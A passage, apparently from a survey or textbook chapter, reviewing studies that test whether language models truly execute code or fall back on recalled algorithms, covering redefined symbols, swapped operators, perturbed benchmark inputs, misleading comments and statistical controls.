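Redefining a symbol changes the output of many programs, so nobody has to design an altered version of each algorithm. But the model has more chances to make mistakes, because it has to understand the new meaning, remember it, and apply it every time the symbol appears. Researchers therefore need to check that a model has understood the new meaning before they blame its wrong answers on habit.

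### Lists that count from one

Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so item 1 of ["a", "b", "c"] is "b". In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it counts from 1, so item 1 of the same list is "a". They asked models to evaluate and write ThonPy programs, using problems from HumanEval. Counting from 1 is an established convention in programming languages such as MATLAB and R.

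ThonPy was one of eleven tasks in which Wu and colleagues changed a usual condition, for example by using base 9 instead of base 10 for addition. They write a task as f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the "world", the set of conditions that apply. Ordinary tests vary only x, while these change w. As with altered algorithms, a drop in score is informative only if the task is about equally hard in both worlds.

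To check that models understood the new conditions, Wu and colleagues also asked much simpler questions whose answers change under those conditions. For ThonPy, these included picking a single item from a list. A model that passes this check but fails the main task has understood the instruction but not applied it throughout the task.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the changed conditions, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones.

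Programming tasks are probably not equally hard in Python and ThonPy. A loop over a three-item list in Python usually produces the positions 0, 1 and 2, but ThonPy numbers the items 1, 2 and 3. A model that executes ThonPy faithfully has to handle mismatches that never arise in ordinary Python, and this extra work could explain part of a drop in performance.

### Swapped function names

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, changed meanings within Python itself. Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions, such as `len`, which gives the length of something, and `print`, which displays it. Their example starts like this:

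```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, the correct way to finish the function is `len(print(x))`. The more natural `print(len(x))` is wrong.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code and put a line like this above each one. They compared two versions of each function's body: the original, which was now wrong, and a copy with the two names exchanged, which was right. A model passed if it gave the correct version a higher probability than the original. Guessing would score 50%, but every model scored zero. A model merely confused by the first line would probably have preferred the correct version some of the time, so the zeros suggest that the models strongly favoured the names' usual meanings.

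Accuracy could not fall below zero, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues also measured how strongly each model preferred the wrong version. In OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT families, larger models preferred it more strongly. The correlation between size and error, on logarithmic scales, was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for OPT. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which specialise in code, showed no clear trend. Each family had only a few sizes, so these correlations are rough.

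Larger models may do worse here because they are better at predicting typical text. Almost nobody swaps `len` and `print`, and a model's probabilities partly reflect what people usually write. The models might therefore have processed the swap correctly and still given ordinary code a higher probability.

A second experiment makes this less likely. The researchers showed chat models both versions and asked them to select the correct one. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 less than 4% of the time. These results are all far worse than guessing. However, all of these models predate reasoning models, and choosing between two pieces of code is a different task from predicting an output.

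### A small language with its rules in the prompt

PLSemanticsBench (Thimmaiah et al., ICML 2026) gives the model a full set of rules instead of a one-line instruction. Its programs are in C*, a much smaller version of C. C* has whole numbers, assignments, if-else branches, while loops, and a few commands for leaving a loop or stopping the program.

The rules come in two notations. The first, small-step semantics, has 78 rules that each cover one tiny operation. Addition needs three of them: one to work out the left side, one to work out the right side, and one to add the results. The second, K semantics, handles addition in a single rule and has 36 numbered rules in total. In small-step notation, the rule that adds two numbers looks roughly like this:

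```
     v3 = v1 + v2
----------------------
<v1 + v2, state> → v3
```

The lower line means that the program replaces v1 + v2 with the value v3, and the upper line defines that value. To make + subtract, the researchers only have to put v1 − v2 in the upper line.

Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the rules in two ways:

- **Operator swap.** Familiar symbols exchange meanings: + with −, * with /, < with >, <= with >=, == with !=, and "and" with "or". The symbols = and % keep their usual meanings, as do words such as `while`.
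- **New symbols.** Letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models rarely encounter, replace the operators and keywords. Each program does what it always did.

Programmers sometimes redefine symbols in real code too. Thimmaiah and colleagues give the example of a Python class that makes `+` subtract, so that `X(10) + X(3)` gives 7.

The prompt contains the rules, a program and a worked example. It tells the model to act as an interpreter, use only the given rules, and report the final value of every variable. An answer counts as correct only if every value is correct.

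Before the main test, the researchers checked whether models could read the rules. In multiple-choice questions with five options, models had to match a rule to its plain-English description, or a description to its rule. Where possible, the wrong options came from closely related rules. Most models were nearly perfect, including on the altered rules, but Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini scored only about 80% to 90% when choosing the small-step rule for a description.

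So most models could understand an altered rule in isolation. The check doesn't show whether they could find the right rule among 78 or keep applying it throughout a program.

### Results on short programs

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested eleven models on 162 programs, typically 19 lines long, which they had adapted by hand from solutions to coding problems. The table shows the percentage of programs for which each model got every final value right. The four models marked with an asterisk are not reasoning models, and their scores are from tests in which they wrote out their steps.

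| Model | K: usual | K: swap | K: new symbols | Small-step: usual | Small-step: swap | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
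| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 81 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o-mini* | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 32B* | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B* | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B* | 70 | 2 | 48 | 68 | 4 | 41 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely dropped when the symbols swapped meanings, while GPT-5-mini lost about 20 points and most of the other models lost far more. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may well do better.

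Writing out the steps raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 29% to 75% under the usual K rules, but it did not help under the swapped rules, where the model scored 4% without written steps and 3% with them. The model may have traced many of these programs carefully while still treating + as addition and < as "less than", so a score near zero doesn't rule out good step-by-step execution under the wrong rules.

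QwQ 32B could apply swapped meanings, since it scored 71% with the K rules, but it scored only 7% on the same programs with the small-step rules. Differences between runs were small, so this gap is not noise. o3-mini did better with the small-step rules (63%) than with K (41%), so neither notation is better for every model, and testing with a single prompt can give a misleading picture of what a model can do.

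Including rules in the prompt can also lower accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B, answering directly, got 50% of programs right with no rules in the prompt and 29% with the usual K rules. The fairest baseline for an altered set of rules is therefore the score with the usual rules in the prompt.

### Why new symbols do less harm

In the table, the new symbols reduced every model's performance less than the swap did, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro under the K rules. This suggests that the main problem with a swapped symbol is interference from its usual meaning. If the main problem were unfamiliarity, the new symbols should have been harder than the swap, because they replace more of the program and lengthen it from a median of 81 tokens to 142.

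New symbols serve much the same purpose as the unfamiliar program in the three-program design. Under the K rules, Llama 3.3 70B scored 75% with the usual symbols, 56% with new ones and 3% with swapped ones. On this reading, unfamiliarity lowered its score by 19 points and interference lowered it by another 53.

The 53 points probably overstate the interference, because models can sometimes guess what new symbols mean. Thimmaiah and colleagues illustrate their method with a loop that counts up to 5. Here is a simplified version, with shapes standing in for the unfamiliar letters:

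```
n = 1;                  n ◆ 1;
while (n < 5) {         ● (n ▲ 5) {
    n = (n + 1);            n ◆ (n ■ 1);
};                      };
```

Even without the rules, many programmers could guess that the code on the right is a loop that adds 1 to n. They would get the correct answer, since the program still does what it always did. If symbols were swapped instead, guessing from their usual meanings would give a wrong answer.

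Interference can also happen in more than one way. A model has to look up or guess the meaning of a new symbol, but it can read a swapped + as addition without ever consulting the rules. Or it may look up the rule, apply it a few times, and then go back to reading + as addition. The final values alone don't distinguish these cases.

Rare letters often take up several tokens each, which might have lowered the scores with new symbols. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini by using symbols that take a single token. Its score with written steps and small-step rules did not improve, going from 21.8% to 19.3%. (The main results give 27% for the same setting with the rare letters, so scores varied somewhat between experiments.)

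### A square root that never starts

An operator swap can also change how much work a program does. Marinov and colleagues use this C* program, which finds the whole-number square root of 10:

```
int i;
int ans;
int n;
i = 1;
n = 10;
while ((i * i) <= n) {
    i = (i + 1);
    ans = (ans + 1);
};
```

Variables in C* start at 0. Under the usual rules, the loop runs while i × i is at most 10, so it runs for i = 1, 2 and 3. The program ends with i = 4 and ans = 3.

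With the operators swapped, `i * i` divides `i` by itself and gives 1, and `<=` means "at least". Since 1 is not at least 10, the loop never starts. The program ends with `i = 1` and `ans = 0`.

The swapped program is much easier to execute because its loop runs zero times instead of three. Many other loops that count up to a limit would stop immediately too. A swap can also cause an error, for example by turning a multiplication by zero into a division by zero.

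Thimmaiah and colleagues report the typical run length for each set of programs, but not separately for the usual and swapped rules, so we can't tell how often the swap shortened a run.

The paper is also unclear about whether the models saw the original code. According to one passage, the programs "remain syntactically identical" when the rules change, but the overview describes transformed programs, and the prompt has placeholders where the operators go. The prompt's worked example adds 10 and 23 to get 33. Under the swapped rules, where + means subtraction and − means addition, this is correct only if the prompt showed the calculation as 10 − 23. So the researchers probably rewrote the programs to match the swapped rules.

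For the square root program, the two possibilities look like this:

| Loop condition in the prompt | Final i under the swapped rules | Final i with the usual meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Original: `(i * i) <= n` | 1 | 4 |
| Rewritten: `(i / i) >= n` | 4 | 1 |

A correct run takes exactly as many steps as before if the researchers rewrote the code, and often fewer if they didn't. Longer runs are therefore unlikely to explain the large drops under the swap.

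The two possibilities differ in what a wrong answer would show about recall. With the original code, a model could wrongly answer 4 either because it recognised a square root routine or because it read each symbol in the usual way. With the rewritten code, 4 is correct, so a model that recognised the routine would get the right answer. The wrong answer, 1, would come from reading individual symbols in the usual way. The low scores are therefore better evidence that models read symbols in the usual way than that they recall whole algorithms.

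### Finding a rule and using it

Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models to list, in order, the rules needed to execute a single statement. With small-step rules, QwQ 32B got 49% of these lists right under the usual meanings and 44% under the swap. Its accuracy on a whole program's final values fell from 98% to 7% under the same swap. Apparently, it could still find the relevant rules almost as well as before but did not use them when it ran a whole program. But finding a rule is easier than using it, because a model can look for the rule that contains a + without working out what the + now does.

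A third task required a complete trace, with every rule and every intermediate state. Only four of the eleven models got any traces right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with small-step rules, at 32% under the usual meanings and 35% under the swap, although it got almost all the final values right. It may have worked out many of those values without going through the rules one by one. A single missing rule also makes the whole trace wrong.

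### Longer programs

Thimmaiah and colleagues also report results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and QwQ 32B on two sets of longer programs. A language model had translated one set from solutions to programming contests, and a random program generator had produced the other. The typical translated program has 106 lines and the typical generated one has 794. These are the scores under the K rules:

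| Model | Translated: usual | Translated: swap | Translated: new symbols | Generated: usual | Generated: swap | Generated: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 85 | 91 | 69 | 26 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96 | 76 | 86 | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| QwQ 32B | 83 | 31 | 61 | 16 | 0 | 3 |

The swap had seemed to barely affect Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs, but on the generated ones it lowered the model's score from 69% to 26%. Using new symbols lowered the score only to 49%. With small-step rules, the swap had a smaller effect, lowering the score from 69% to 39%. A model can therefore follow altered rules well on a short program and go back to the usual meanings on a harder one.

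The number of steps doesn't explain this on its own. Translated and generated programs typically run for a similar number of steps, 180 and 190, yet the swap lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the translated ones by only 9 points. The generated programs contain more complicated conditions, with many operators to read correctly. They also have no purpose, so a strange intermediate value isn't a sign that something has gone wrong.

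Counting individual variables shows the difference more clearly. On the generated programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% of the final values right under the usual K rules, 85% with new symbols and 53% under the swap. Many of its failures with new symbols therefore came from one or two wrong values in a program, while the errors spread much further under the swap. One misread comparison can send a program into the wrong branch and change many later values.

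### Predicting whether a program runs

A model has to produce a lot of correct output to give final values and traces. In the 2026 study by Marinov and colleagues, the model only has to predict whether a C* program will run and, if not, which rule the program breaks.

The researchers started with 491 working programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each, for a total of 2,946 programs. Each copy has one of these errors:

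- dividing by zero
- taking a remainder (%) after division by zero
- using a variable before declaring it
- using `break` outside a loop
- using `continue` outside a loop

They tested nine open models from the Ministral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. These are the results for the three strongest on the short, human-written programs, with written steps for the two that are not reasoning models:

| Model | K: usual | K: swap | K: new symbols | Small-step: usual | Small-step: swap | Small-step: new symbols |
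|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 | 98 | 71 | 88 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99 | 79 | 91 | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99 | 81 | 72 | 97 | 78 | 68 |

Across all models and both notations, the median drop was 19 points under the swap and 32 points with new symbols. Thimmaiah and colleagues found the reverse, but the choice of errors could explain the difference.

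The swap leaves `break`, `continue`, variable declarations and the remainder symbol unchanged. Of the five errors, only division by zero directly involves a swapped symbol. Marinov and colleagues rewrote their programs to match the new rules, so `3045 / 0` becomes `3045 * 0`, where `*` now means division. A model that reads `*` as multiplication predicts that the program will run.

A model that ignored the swap could therefore still be right about the working programs and those with the other four errors. These five kinds each make up a sixth of the total, so the model would score about 83%. The three strongest models scored between 71% and 81%, close to that figure. They could have lost the remaining points on errors inside loops, because a loop that runs under the swapped rules may never start under the usual ones. Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy on division by zero fell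 under the swap, which fits this explanation.

New symbols affect more of the errors than swapped symbols do, because a model has to work out which symbols mean `while`, `break` and `continue`. Accuracy fell most on the errors that depend on these keywords, so the results don't show that new symbols are harder in general.

Performance was worse on the long generated programs. With the K rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 89% under the usual meanings, 58% under the swap and 68% with new symbols. Because 58% is well below 83%, ignoring the swap can't be the model's only problem on these programs.

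Some wrong answers were minor mistakes in naming the rule. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. A fairer measure of whether models follow the swapped rules would count such answers as correct and include only the programs whose result depends on a swapped symbol.

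## What do new inputs and harmless rewrites of the code add?

An altered algorithm tests whether a model relies on what a familiar routine usually does. A model may also have memorised the answer to a particular test question, so researchers give it the same program with new inputs. Or it may succeed only when the code is worded a certain way, so they make changes that don't affect what the code does, such as renaming variables.

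Neither test would catch a model that recalls bubble sort:

| Change to a bubble sort question | Correct output | A model that memorised the answer to this question | A model that recalls the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New list | Different | Wrong | Right |
| Renamed variables | Same | Right, if it still recognises the question | Right |
| > changed to < | Different | Wrong | Wrong |

### New inputs for published programs

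Spiess and colleagues started with the 800 short Python functions in CRUXEval. They slightly changed each published input while keeping its type (a list stayed a list), then ran the function to get the new output. They kept the 684 functions for which they found ten new inputs that ran without an error.

They tested 14 models, 11 of them open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the three commercial models and three of the open ones. The last column gives the share of programs for which a model got every output right.

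| Model | Published inputs | New inputs | Every output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10% | 99.36% | 97.16% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78% | 96.61% | 82.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12% | 79.61% | 56.14% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.25% | 65.06% | 33.48% |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.20% | 43.26% | 4.39% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 40.94% | 41.81% | 16.81% |

The eleven open models lost only 1.1 points on average, so there is little sign that they had memorised the published answers. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs, but GPT-5.2 lost almost 20 points.

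Nemotron 7B and Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B got about the same share of new inputs right, but Qwen got every output right on nearly four times as many programs (last column). Qwen's correct answers were more concentrated in particular programs than Nemotron's.

Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions in each run, which are the points where the program checks a condition or whether to continue a loop. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 59% on runs with at most one decision and 34% on runs with more than 27. Models that execute the code but sometimes make mistakes along the way would produce this pattern, though programs with long runs may also be harder in other ways. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model whose accuracy rose with the number of decisions.

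### Programs that stop with an error

Some of the new inputs made a function stop with an error, which Python calls an exception. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of these cases and asked the three commercial models to predict the output as before. GPT-5.2 named the right exception in 14.8% of them, Gemini 3 Pro in 48.6%, and GPT-5 Nano in 72.0%.

This was largely due to the prompt, which came from the original benchmark, where every function returns a value. Its instructions were to fill in that value and add nothing else. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to report exceptions, along with one example, GPT-5.2's score rose to 80.6%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 98.2% and GPT-5 Nano 88.5%.

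Even the 14.8% may be too high. An answer counted as correct if it contained the exception's name or its message. When a program looks up a missing dictionary key, Python raises a KeyError, and the message is only the missing key. The models had to repeat the function's input in their answers, so an answer could contain the key by accident. GPT-5.2 scored 83% on the 54 KeyErrors and no more than 25% on any other type of exception. Without the KeyErrors, its score would be 10%.

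### Rewriting the code

Next, Spiess and colleagues kept the published inputs and changed the code. In one version of the benchmark, they renamed the variables with names from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names were typical of real code but usually unrelated to the function. In another, they swapped operands or blocks of code, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, or inserted code that has no effect. None of these changes altered the correct output.

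| Model | Original code | Renamed variables | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |

Most of the open models lost only a few points. GPT-5 Nano lost almost no points on new inputs but nine on rewritten code, which suggests that it could execute the functions but was less accurate when they were written in certain ways. GPT-5.2 again lost more than 20 points.

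### GPT-5.2's missing advantage

Another of the study's results makes GPT-5.2's drop look stranger. Spiess and colleagues wanted to know whether their improved prompt, which mentioned exceptions and told the model to track types, would also help on programs that run normally. They therefore repeated the test of published and new inputs with the reworded prompt. GPT-5.2's score on the published inputs fell from 99.12% to 76.17%, almost exactly its score on the new ones:

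| Code | Inputs | Prompt | GPT-5.2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Published | Original | 99.1% |
| Published | New | Original | 79.6% |
| Renamed | Published | Original | 75.8% |
| Rewritten | Published | Original | 76.4% |
| Published | Published | Reworded | 76.2% |
| Published | New | Reworded | 76.0% |

The reworded prompt itself caused some errors. In about 4% of the cases that GPT-5.2 had previously got right, it now predicted an exception that does not occur. This can explain the four points it lost on new inputs, but not all of the 23 points it lost on the published ones. Spiess and colleagues write that the causes of the remaining errors are unclear.

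GPT-5.2 may have memorised the published questions. CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, and its answers are online. OpenAI's model page *GPT-5.2* gives a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, so the benchmark could easily have been in the training data.

But the memorisation would have to be extensive and fragile. Suppose GPT-5.2 can work out 79.6% of the published answers, as it did with new inputs. To score 99.1%, it would need to have memorised about 96% of the answers it could not work out. It would then have to fail to recall almost all of them when the instructions changed but the code, input and answer did not, and again when variables were renamed. This could happen if the model had trained on the benchmark's exact prompts, but we would still expect some of the smaller edits to leave a question recognisable.

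The amount of reasoning may also explain at least part of the pattern. Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", and at that setting users should encourage the model to think or outline its steps. The benchmark's prompt instead forbade extra information. GPT-5.2 was therefore probably answering directly.

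This could also explain why the much smaller GPT-5 Nano beat it on new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed model, and that compression made it less prone to overfitting. But Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type* lists medium effort as the default for all models before GPT-5.1, which include GPT-5 Nano. The comparison was therefore probably between a small model that reasoned and a large one that did not.

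The default setting can explain why GPT-5.2 usually scored between 75% and 80%. It can't explain the 99% on the published questions if every run used the same setting. A score that high would be normal for a model that reasons, so that run may have used a different setting. Nothing in the paper indicates this, but one unusual run would produce the same pattern as fragile memorisation.

Two checks could help decide between these explanations. OpenAI's interface shows how many tokens a model uses for reasoning, so a researcher could repeat the original run and see whether GPT-5.2 reasoned. The researcher could also count how often the model gives the published answer when it gets a new input. If the model memorised that answer, it should often give it by mistake, just as a model that recalls a standard algorithm should often give the standard answer for an altered one.

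For now, the drop from 99% to 80% is weak evidence about how well GPT-5.2 follows code. OpenAI has since replaced the model, and the study did not test it with reasoning turned on.

### Misleading names and comments

Harmless rewrites can also include false clues. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 questions, the 800 from CRUXEval and 479 based on contest solutions from the programming site LeetCode. They changed the code's structure in some tests and added false statements in plain English in others. None of the changes affected the correct answer.

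An earlier version of the study, *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), gives the results in detail. These are the average losses, in percentage points, when models answered directly:

| Change | CRUXEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names for functions and variables | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| More complicated conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Useless extra code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of these | 13.2 | 15.5 |
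| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False messages in print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| False hints about what the program does | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Neutral names lowered scores more on the LeetCode questions than on CRUXEval because the LeetCode functions originally had meaningful names, while every CRUXEval function is already called `f`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost 17 points on the LeetCode questions. This supports using neutral names in tests of altered algorithms.

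Models in the study lost an average of 23.2% of their original scores, with the three structural changes together making up half the weight in that average. When models wrote out their steps, the average loss fell to 13.8%. Telling them to ignore comments made little difference when they answered directly. It helped more when they wrote out their steps, but DeepSeek-V3 still scored 82% on LeetCode questions with false comments, compared with 92% on the clean code.

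The reasoning models did well on everything except false hints. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini answered all the clean LeetCode questions correctly but lost 28 points when the code contained a false hint. The same model lost almost nothing on Yang and colleagues' altered functions, so it could handle a changed operator in a familiar function and still be misled by a false statement about what a program does. Relying on a comment can be reasonable, since programmers usually write comments to help the reader, but in this test the code itself showed that the hint was wrong.

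DeepSeek-R1 and the open reasoning model QwQ-32B lost about one point or less on the same questions, although their reasoning became more than twice as long. On four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B generated more than 32,000 tokens. In the case Lam and colleagues examined closely, it first reached the right answer, then reconsidered it because of the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

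### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tested six small models, with at most eight billion parameters each, on the 479 LeetCode questions. They asked the models for both an answer and an explanation, and a human expert read the explanations for the correct answers.

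| Model | Correct answers | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 13% |
| SemCoder | 48% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 | 41% | 61% |
| GraniteCode | 34% | 42% |
| Mistral | 32% | 50% |

(The sixth model, CodeGemma, got 39% right, about half of them with flawed reasoning.)

Llama 3.2 got more answers right than Mistral, but only 16% of its answers were both correct and well reasoned, the same as Mistral's. SemCoder did much better, probably because its training included explanations of how programs run. Four of the six models could try up to five times, with a message after each wrong answer, which gave them more chances to guess. But a flawed explanation doesn't prove that a model guessed, since it may not describe how the model reached the answer.

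Orvalho and Kwiatkowska then changed the code in five ways that preserved its meaning: renaming variables, reversing comparisons, swapping if-else branches, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and moving the last pass of a loop outside it. No change lowered any model's score by more than about eight points, so the models look fairly stable.

Their individual answers were much less stable. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 62% on the LeetCode questions both before and after renaming, but it got 83% right in at least one version. It therefore solved about 21% of the questions only after renaming and, since its overall score stayed the same, must have solved roughly as many only before. Two independent attempts, each with a 62% chance of success on every question, would get 86% right at least once.

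Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that the models rely on syntax instead of meaning. They may be right, but their combined score rises whenever answers vary, whatever the reason. For all five changes together, it reached 93% for Qwen2.5-Coder, partly because the model had many more attempts. Running the original questions several times would show how much the answers vary when the code stays the same.

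Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, used a stricter measure. They collected 255 programs that solve the same 60 problems in different ways, and gave a model credit for a problem only if it predicted every output of every program correctly. GPT-5 did this for 84.6% of problems. (The reported percentages fit a total of 91 problems better than 60.)

Models generally did best on programs written by models from the same company, which suggests that a familiar style helps. But models from other companies did second best on code from OpenAI's models, so that code may also have been easier to follow.

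Gao and colleagues also asked about values partway through a run, such as a variable's value after the second pass through a loop. GPT-5 got 19% of these right with a plain prompt and 65% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers take the low score as a sign that models reach correct outputs without reasoning correctly about the steps.

But the older and generally weaker Claude 3.7 scored 62% with the same plain prompt. OpenAI's o3 scored 10%, then 68% with step-by-step prompting. The low scores with the plain prompt probably understate how well GPT-5 and o3 can follow the code, since both were so good at predicting its output. The plain prompt may have led them to answer in a form that the scoring did not accept, or without enough reasoning. The scores with step-by-step prompting are better evidence, and even with that prompting the models got about a third of the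 questions wrong.

### Comparing whole classes of program

Tests that use new inputs or harmless rewrites stay close to one program. Yang and colleagues instead compared classes of programs: the common and random list functions described earlier, and solutions to LeetCode contests. For each class, they counted how often a model gave the answer for the wrong version of a program, which they call reversion.

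If a model mixes recall and execution in the way described earlier, the standard answer's share of all answers to the altered version should equal the drop in accuracy. For the common functions, the two figures are close:

| Model | Drop in accuracy | Standard answers to the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54.4 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35.4 points | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.2 points | 28.5% |
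| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.2 points | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.9 points | 16.0% |
| o3-mini | 0.1 points | 0.0% |

(The last column leaves out functions that return true or false, so the match is approximate.)

About 86% of DeepSeek-Coder's wrong answers on the altered functions were the answer the standard algorithm would give, compared with only about 30% expected from its scores on random programs. This is much stronger evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy alone. The model was probably better at executing ordinary-looking code than its scores on random programs implied, perhaps because those programs were harder to read.

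Misreading the changed symbol could also produce the standard answer, but a model that often misread symbols would do so in random programs too. DeepSeek-Coder gave the original program's answer for only 7.6% of the altered random programs, and GPT-4o for 0.2%. Both models made this mistake far more often when the code was familiar.

Longer functions made the problem worse. On common functions of about 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder scored 80 points lower on the altered versions than on the originals, and 77% of its answers on the altered versions were the ones the standard function would give. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to perfect at every length.

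Yang and colleagues used the LeetCode solutions to separate familiarity with particular programs from familiarity with common ways of writing code. They compared 184 problems based on solutions written before the models' training cutoffs with 190 based on later solutions. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's score on the unaltered code fell from 46.8% on the older problems to 34.5% on the newer ones, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 83.2% to 75.4%. GPT-4o's score fell by only about two points, and o3-mini's hardly fell at all. Some of these differences may come from the newer problems being harder.

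Even on the newer problems, GPT-4o gave the original program's answer for 8.6% of the altered versions. It made the opposite mistake, giving the altered version's answer for an original program, only 3.7% of the time. The difference supports the earlier suggestion that newly written solutions still contain familiar patterns.

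## What besides recall could make a model fail the altered version?

A model that gives the Fibonacci number for a Padovan routine has probably recalled it. But many studies report only that accuracy fell on altered code, which can happen for other reasons. The altered program may be harder to execute, or the model may have detected the change but treated it as a mistake. If there were few runs, the drop may also be due to chance.

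### Harder steps

Some altered versions take more work than the originals. The unfamiliar third program described earlier can show whether this explains a lower score, as long as it has the same number and kind of steps as the altered version. This one would do for the alternating sum:

```python
def h(n):
    t = 7
    for i in range(n):
        t = (t - i if t%2==0 else t + 3)
    return t
```

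Like the alternating sum, the program checks on each pass whether a number is even and then does one addition or subtraction. It returns −3 for n = 10, and a model has no familiar result to recall.

If a model does much better on this program than on the alternating sum, the extra steps can't explain its failures on the alternating sum. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because the alternating sum has an easy shortcut. Each even number minus the odd number after it gives −1, so the ten numbers from 0 to 9 give −5. The unfamiliar program's pattern, which alternates between adding 3 and subtracting i, is harder to spot, so a model might do worse there only because it has to go through every step.

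### Correcting a supposed bug

The line `n = n+1` at the top of a primality test looks like a mistake. A model that reads the code closely could treat it as one and answer for n instead of n + 1. Recall would produce the same answer, so counting standard answers would not distinguish this correction from recall.

One control is to say in the prompt that the code is exactly as intended and ask for the output an interpreter would return. Another is to ask for both this code's output and the usual algorithm's output. A model that had silently corrected the code should be able to give both, while one that still fails to detect the change would give the same answer twice.

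Both prompts hint that something about the code is unusual, which may make a model read more carefully. A higher score with the hint therefore doesn't prove that the model was correcting bugs without it. Researchers can check the reasoning the model wrote before it got the hint. If that reasoning mentions the extra line and dismisses it as an error, the model did not overlook the line. Researchers should also add the same hint to the standard algorithm to check whether it makes models look for changes that aren't there.

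The wording of a prompt can lead a model to predict the wrong result. GPT-5.2 rarely predicted that a program would stop with an error until Spiess and colleagues told it to report errors. They suspect that models trained to follow instructions tend to supply a plausible normal output when the prompt seems to call for one.

Bug correction probably wasn't the main problem in the first test of the five pairs, though. La Malfa and colleagues found that asking for a full trace, which gave the model little opportunity to report what the programmer meant, raised scores on the altered versions only slightly.

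### Answering without reasoning

A model may recall an answer that it could have worked out if it had reasoned first. To test this, researchers can run the same questions at several levels of reasoning effort. If a model always gets the standard algorithm right, but its score on the altered version rises from 40% to 98% as effort increases, it can handle the altered code but falls back on recall when it answers quickly. The test should also include the unfamiliar program, because more reasoning would probably raise the score there too.

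Low effort may be the reason a model recalls the algorithm, so it is not an alternative explanation to recall in the way that harder steps are. But it calls into question the stronger claim that the model cannot follow the code.

Studies need to report the effort setting, since the defaults differ between models. Spiess and colleagues kept the defaults because developers often don't change them. That is a sensible way to measure what a typical user will get, but it can underestimate what a model can do.

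### How much fifty runs can show

The 95% margin of error for a score p from n independent runs is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% from 50 runs, this gives the 14-point margin mentioned earlier. The margin for the difference between two such scores is larger, at about 20 points, because both scores are uncertain. Halving a margin takes four times as many runs.

Researchers can get more out of the same number of runs by giving both versions of an algorithm the same inputs and comparing the results one input at a time. Imagine that a model sorts 50 lists with ordinary bubble sort and the same 50 with the descending version. It gets 40 right on the ordinary version and 32 on the descending one. The table shows two of the ways this could happen:

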